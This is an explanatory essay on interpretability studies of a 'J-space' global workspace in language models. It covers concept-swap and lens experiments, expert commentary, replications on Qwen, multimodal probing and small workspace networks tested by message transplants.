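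A test with line lengths avoids the problem because the same information serves different tasks. A model counts the characters in a line so that it can break lines at a consistent width. While it was continuing a text, no count appeared in the J-space, and swapping numbers there did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the line length, numbers appeared there, and the swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S.

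They also removed the ten strongest J-space patterns at every token, except those for words the model was about to write. The model classified sentiment, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in a passage roughly as well as before. But on prompts like the one about the spider, the heaviest removal brought accuracy close to zero. Accuracy on mathematical problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once, presumably because the written text then held the intermediate results.

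### Twenty-five patterns, a few ideas

About 25 patterns are typically active at once in the middle layers, far more than the three or four items people can hold without rehearsal or grouping. But several patterns can belong to one idea. After the model had read the single word "shark", for example, the lens also picked up "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean".

Gurnee and colleagues estimated how many ideas the J-space holds at once by having the model read lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, about six of those already read were present at any point across the middle layers combined, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words all belonged to one category, nearly the whole list was present after the first few items, including words the model had not yet reached. The J-space seemed to represent the category through its members. When a list switched from animals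 to colours, a single colour word displaced most of the animals.

The researchers also looked for a threshold. They blended the model's inputs for two country names in varying proportions and placed the blend after phrases such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". Activity in the early layers followed the proportions fairly smoothly. From about the layer where the J-space begins, activity stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. At the most ambiguous blend, some sentences produced one country and some the other.

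That looks like the two-state pattern Sergent and colleagues found in people listening to faint vowels. However, their listeners responded differently to repetitions of the same sound, while the model's responses varied because the sentences differed. The network settles on one interpretation, but the experiment does not show that a second content must wait until the first has been processed.

### Loops the model lacks

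*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* contains responses to the findings from outside experts, invited and published by Anthropic. In one essay, Dehaene and Naccache say they think the 25 patterns may best be understood as a single "state of mind". They had asked for evidence of ignition and of interference between tasks, and Gurnee's team added experiments in reply. The model could hold two concepts at the same token, but did worse at arithmetic while holding another concept. Dehaene and Naccache call this drop moderate and say it is unclear whether the model's limits resemble people's.

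Dehaene and Naccache think the most important difference is that a language model has almost no recurrence, the looping signals that sustain an ignition in the brain. Activity passes through the model's layers once per token and cannot go back. They mention two partial substitutes: successive layers can carry out successive steps, as they did with 21, 42 and 49, and each token the model writes becomes input for the next.

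The missing loops could matter for felt cognitive unity because, in the brain-based theory, a content that sustains itself also blocks others, so contents have to take turns. Turn-taking is less necessary in a language model, whose attention mechanism can reach every earlier token equally well, so a content that has left the J-space need not be lost. If people experience one thought after another because contents block each other, a network that can retrieve any earlier content might have a workspace without that kind of sequence.

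Dehaene and Naccache also point out that a conversation does not permanently change the model's connections, so the model probably has no sense of a continuing self. They wonder whether researchers could partition a model so that it had two J-spaces that sometimes disagreed, as a split-brain patient's hemispheres may. Such a model could show whether two workspaces produce two self-descriptions, without the stray cues that complicate work with patients.

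The J-space influences how a model describes experience. When Gurnee and colleagues asked several models to narrate their stream of consciousness and suppressed part of the J-space, the descriptions stayed fluent but became detached and mechanical. The same happened when the models described an imagined person waiting by the phone for bad news, so the J-space seems to support language about experience in general. The experiment gives no evidence that the J-space contains an impression of a single reasoner.

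### A set, a stream or a workspace

Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, separate three claims that "global workspace" can run together:

- **Privileged set:** some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning.
- **Privileged stream:** these representations also form a unified whole, for example because shared mechanisms control how they enter and what they affect.
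- **Workspace:** the stream also connects specialised modules and sends the same content to all of them.

They consider the evidence for a privileged set strong and the evidence for a stream suggestive. They doubt that the experiments establish the full workspace that the theory describes, since nobody has found clearly separate modules in these models. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this too.

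The difference between a set and a stream is crucial for felt cognitive unity. A system might report the results of its arithmetic through one mechanism and its plans for a poem through another. Both would be accessible, so the system would have a privileged set. But a sum and a rhyme would not compete for capacity, and neither would influence what came next. Nothing in the system would correspond to one reasoner turning from arithmetic to poetry. In a stream, the sum and the rhyme would draw on the same limited capacity, and each content would help determine the next.

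The argument from broadcast to unity also requires memory, speech and action to use the same content. A stream that affects all three could make this possible, even in a network without clearly separated modules. For this argument, matching Baars's architecture in full therefore matters less than evidence that the accessible contents belong together.

There is some evidence of this kind. The J-space can hold only a few unrelated ideas at once, which suggests that they share a common resource, and the spider experiment shows that one content can determine the next. Gurnee and colleagues also found that some attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, copy J-space contents especially strongly and faithfully. In one test, they planted a concept in the J-space and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Disabling the top 1 per cent of these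 heads cut correct reports from 54 to 9 per cent, while disabling random heads did not lower the rate.

Butlin and colleagues find this inconclusive. The heads' scores are averages, so different heads might each carry only fragments of the J-space. The capacity estimate has a similar weakness, because the lens can detect only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and a model may hold others.

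The way the lens works could also explain why its patterns have such wide effects. It identifies activity that influences later output, so it should tend to find influential patterns even if they have little else in common. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) conclude that the lens is biased towards coherent features, roughly those along which small disturbances grow strongly and consistently as they pass through the network. They say this bias explains earlier results with the lens, and they take no position on whether such features form a global workspace.

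*A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory* gives a sharper test for distinguishing a unified channel from a collection of useful parts. A group of units may include some that receive well and others that broadcast well, but if no route connects them, nothing the group receives is sent on. The measure therefore counts only activity that enters the group, passes through it and affects the rest of the network. In a simulated network of 64 units, it identified a planted group of four that did all this, and rejected decoys that only received, only sent or passed on little variety. Researchers have yet to show that the J-space as a whole would pass such a test.

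Researchers could also test for interference by having a model plan a rhyme while it does sums of varying difficulty. If harder sums displaced the planned rhyme from the J-space, and the same happened with many other pairs of unrelated tasks, the contents would be competing for one stream. If only similar tasks interfered, separate mechanisms would be more likely.

### What other models show

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, repeated some of the experiments with collaborators on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose internal workings anyone can inspect. Swaps had weak but positive effects on the model's reports, and the team had moderate success in getting it to hold a concept in mind. The layers divided less cleanly, into two or three overlapping bands where Gurnee's team had found one. Tests with several languages and with spelling mistakes worked, but tests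 with poetry and arithmetic failed, which Nanda thinks may be due to errors in the replication or to the model being less capable.

The replication also had weak results on two-step questions like the spider example. Swapping the final answers worked better than swapping the intermediate concepts, as expected if the model represents France and Paris as closely related and needs no intermediate step. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy. Despite these failures, Nanda is convinced that language models have a "cognitive space" for intermediate results, but takes no strong view on whether it counts as a global workspace.

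Nanda also explains why training might produce a shared workspace. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" whether or not a question about his sport follows. Many later operations might need that fact, so it is efficient to store it in a form they can all read. A fact that only one circuit uses doesn't need to be stored this way. This is an argument for coordination, since it explains why specialized circuits would share their results but not why any reasoning would happen in the shared space.

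A workspace that connects different specialists should also work across the senses. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, adapted the lens to models that process both images and text. They found concepts such as an object's identity or colour in the visual part of a model. In the language part, the question determined which of these concepts became most accessible. Changing a concept also changed the answers to several kinds of question. These functions were similar across model families, although their internal organisation differed. In one model they followed through training, concepts became accessible early, but the model selected them reliably only later. This fits the view that selecting a concept and making it widely available are separate abilities.

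### What the swaps change

If a workspace is a general search process, giving it a new goal should make the system find a new plan. The best-known J-space experiments did not do this.

| Exchange | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| France for China | The country in the question | The request for a capital, language or continent |
| Spider for ant | An intermediate result | The request for a number of legs |
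| "Fight" for "light" | The planned last word of a line | The task of completing a rhyming couplet |
| "Repeat" for "switch" | The rule for the next choice | The task of responding to the last outcome |

Replacing France with China is like giving the route-finding program A* a different starting point but the same destination. The route changes because the input has changed. The replacement shows that several operations use the same content, as a broadcast requires, but it doesn't show how the model selects which operation to perform.

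The rhyme example comes closer to a change of goal. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model was going to write "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" in the J-space, the model chose "morning" instead of "coming", so the line ended in "morning light". The planned word worked somewhat like a goal, since an earlier word changed to suit it. But the model need not have compared any alternatives, because "morning" often comes before "light". The poetry tests also failed to replicate in Qwen.

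In the "repeat" and "switch" experiment, the researchers showed the model a series of choices between A and B that ended with A, then told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. When they exchanged the two strategies, the model's next choice reversed. This changed how the model responded to the outcome, but the strategy was already a complete plan, which a search process would have had to find.

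The J-space may sometimes contain a standard that answers have to meet. Dehaene and Naccache describe an experiment in which a passage mentioned croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. The model had to name either the country the passage implied or a different one. Removing "France" from the early part of the J-space hardly affected the model's ability to name the implied country, but it said "France" about five times as often when it had to name a different one. The model seems to need the representation to reject an answer. If so, the J-space would supply the answer to avoid, and other circuits might reject it.

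Nanda's group found signs that the workspace can also contain something like an operation. When Qwen read an ambiguous line that might have come from a song, the lens picked up Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean", followed shortly by "song" or "poem". These tokens were less common when the context made the genre clear. The evidence that they influence Qwen's interpretation is still preliminary.

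None of these results meets the five-part test for a general search process, because none shows the J-space generating a range of candidates or evaluating them against a goal. A better experiment would ask the model to pick the cheapest train from an unfamiliar timetable without writing out its reasoning. The researchers would then replace "cheapest" with "fastest" in the J-space. If the model chose the fastest train across many timetables, and similar replacements worked for many different goals, the J-space would be carrying a goal that guided the rest of the model. To show that the model searched, the researchers would also need traces of the rejected trains and evidence that those traces affected the choice.

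Such a search would have to be short, because the number of steps a model can take before producing a token depends on how many layers it has. A longer search probably has to go through the text the model writes.

### A router that learns when to stop

Networks built around a workspace are much easier to take apart. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen trained one to add by counting. It has an input module that supplies a digit, an increment module that adds one, and an output module that gives the answer. A router controls how much each contributes to the workspace at every step:

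> workspace = (input gate × input) + (increment gate × incremented content) + (output gate × output)

The values of the three gates add up to 1. To add 3 to 4, the router first opens the input gate, which puts 4 in the workspace. It then opens the increment gate three times, giving 5, 6 and 7, and finally opens the output gate. Answers keep only the last digit, so adding 5 to 7 gives 2.

The trained network answered every test problem correctly when the digits were in a simple code, and 90 per cent of them when the digits were handwritten. The researchers also tested whether it could add amounts left out of its training. It did better than two standard kinds of network, an LSTM and a Transformer, in all but one of the comparisons. It also took longer to add larger numbers, as expected if it was counting, whereas the other networks seemed to retrieve memorised answers directly.

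The network learned a procedure that it could reuse for a new amount. But the router receives only the instruction, not the contents of the workspace, so it has to open the increment gate the right number of times without checking the total. If a researcher changed the 5 to an 8 halfway through, the router could not detect the change. In the version with handwritten digits, the network often continued to increment after giving its answer.

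The network does not evaluate alternatives when it adds. It learned the right order of operations over thousands of training rounds, and for the handwritten digits the researchers even supplied the correct order while the increment module was learning. Changing the instruction from 3 to 4 changes the network's goal, but only within a very small range. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen suggest letting future routers respond to the contents of the workspace and its modules. Such a router could at least react to a wrong result, as a search must.

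### Whether the modules use the broadcast

A network can have a workspace, and even depend on it, without using it in the way the theory describes. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) tested this with a small language model made of four modules. One module stores who holds each object, another stores where each person is, and the other two have no memory and only compete for the workspace. To answer "Where is the football?", the model has to combine information from the first two modules.

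The obvious tests cannot show how it does so. The first module might broadcast the holder's name for the second to look up. But if one module has access to both kinds of fact, it might work out the whole answer and broadcast that for the other to repeat. In both cases the model would answer correctly, and would fail if someone cut the connection.

He and Wu transplanted a message from one story into another. In the original story, Jeff has the football in the room, and Bill is at the hospital. In the donor story, Bill has the football in the kitchen. The answer shows what the location module did with the transplanted message.

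| What the location module does | Its answer |
|---|---|
| Ignores the message | Room |
| Repeats the donor story's answer | Kitchen |
| Looks up Bill in its own memory | Hospital |

After the transplant, the answer matched the one a lookup predicted in 97.2 per cent of 2,048 cases, up from 0.4 per cent before it. He and Wu then left the transplanted message in place but restored the location module's original memory queries, and the original answer returned in all but one case. The broadcast therefore worked by changing which record the module retrieved. In another version, one message served three modules that held people's locations, colours and access rights, and all three combined it correctly with the information they held 84 per cent of the time.

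This is coordination on a very small scale. The workspace delivers a name, and a specialist uses it to find information that the sender did not have. Neither the workspace nor the specialist compares possible plans.

The outcome depended on training as well as design. He and Wu trained two models with the same architecture, in which the sending module could read both sets of facts. While training one of them, they scrambled the receiving module's facts so that only the sender could find the answer. Both models answered almost every question correctly with the workspace and failed without it. But when given a transplanted message, the model trained on scrambled facts repeated the donor's answer in 511 of 512 cases, while the other combined the message with its own facts in all 512.

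Another design let the model bypass its workspace. It had four modules, competition and a broadcast, but one module could read all the facts. Two models with this design answered every test question correctly. When He and Wu blocked the broadcast from reaching the modules, 2,017 of 2,048 answers were still correct, and replacing the broadcast with one from another story changed no answers. The module with all the facts was doing both steps by itself.

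That model contains a single reasoner in a fairly literal sense, though only for a narrow set of questions. Someone who discovered its competition and broadcast might conclude that they unified its behaviour, when the unity came from one module that did not depend on the others. Researchers could make the same mistake about brains. Finding a content in many regions shows that it is available there, but to know that the regions use it, researchers would have to change the content and see what each region did with it.

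Damage can mislead in the opposite direction, by making a workspace that is in use look unnecessary. He and Wu gave two models a second route between their modules and trained them to manage with or without the workspace. Blocking the workspace reduced correct answers by only 22 out of 512 in one model and 6 in the other. Yet a transplanted message changed 76 and 134 answers, respectively, to the ones a lookup predicted. The models were therefore using the workspace, but the other route could take over when it failed. Similarly, a patient who reasons well after losing part of a proposed workspace might have been using it before the injury.

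He and Wu suggest the J-space as a target for their method. The France–China exchange already has something in common with that method, since the answer "Beijing" combines the new country with knowledge stored elsewhere in the model. They have also tried transplants in a small pretrained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which wrote a name and later had to look up that person's code in a table. Transplanting the representation of a different name raised the number of answers that matched a lookup of that name from 12 to 71 out of 128. The effect was weaker than in the purpose-built model, where the researchers knew every route a message could take.
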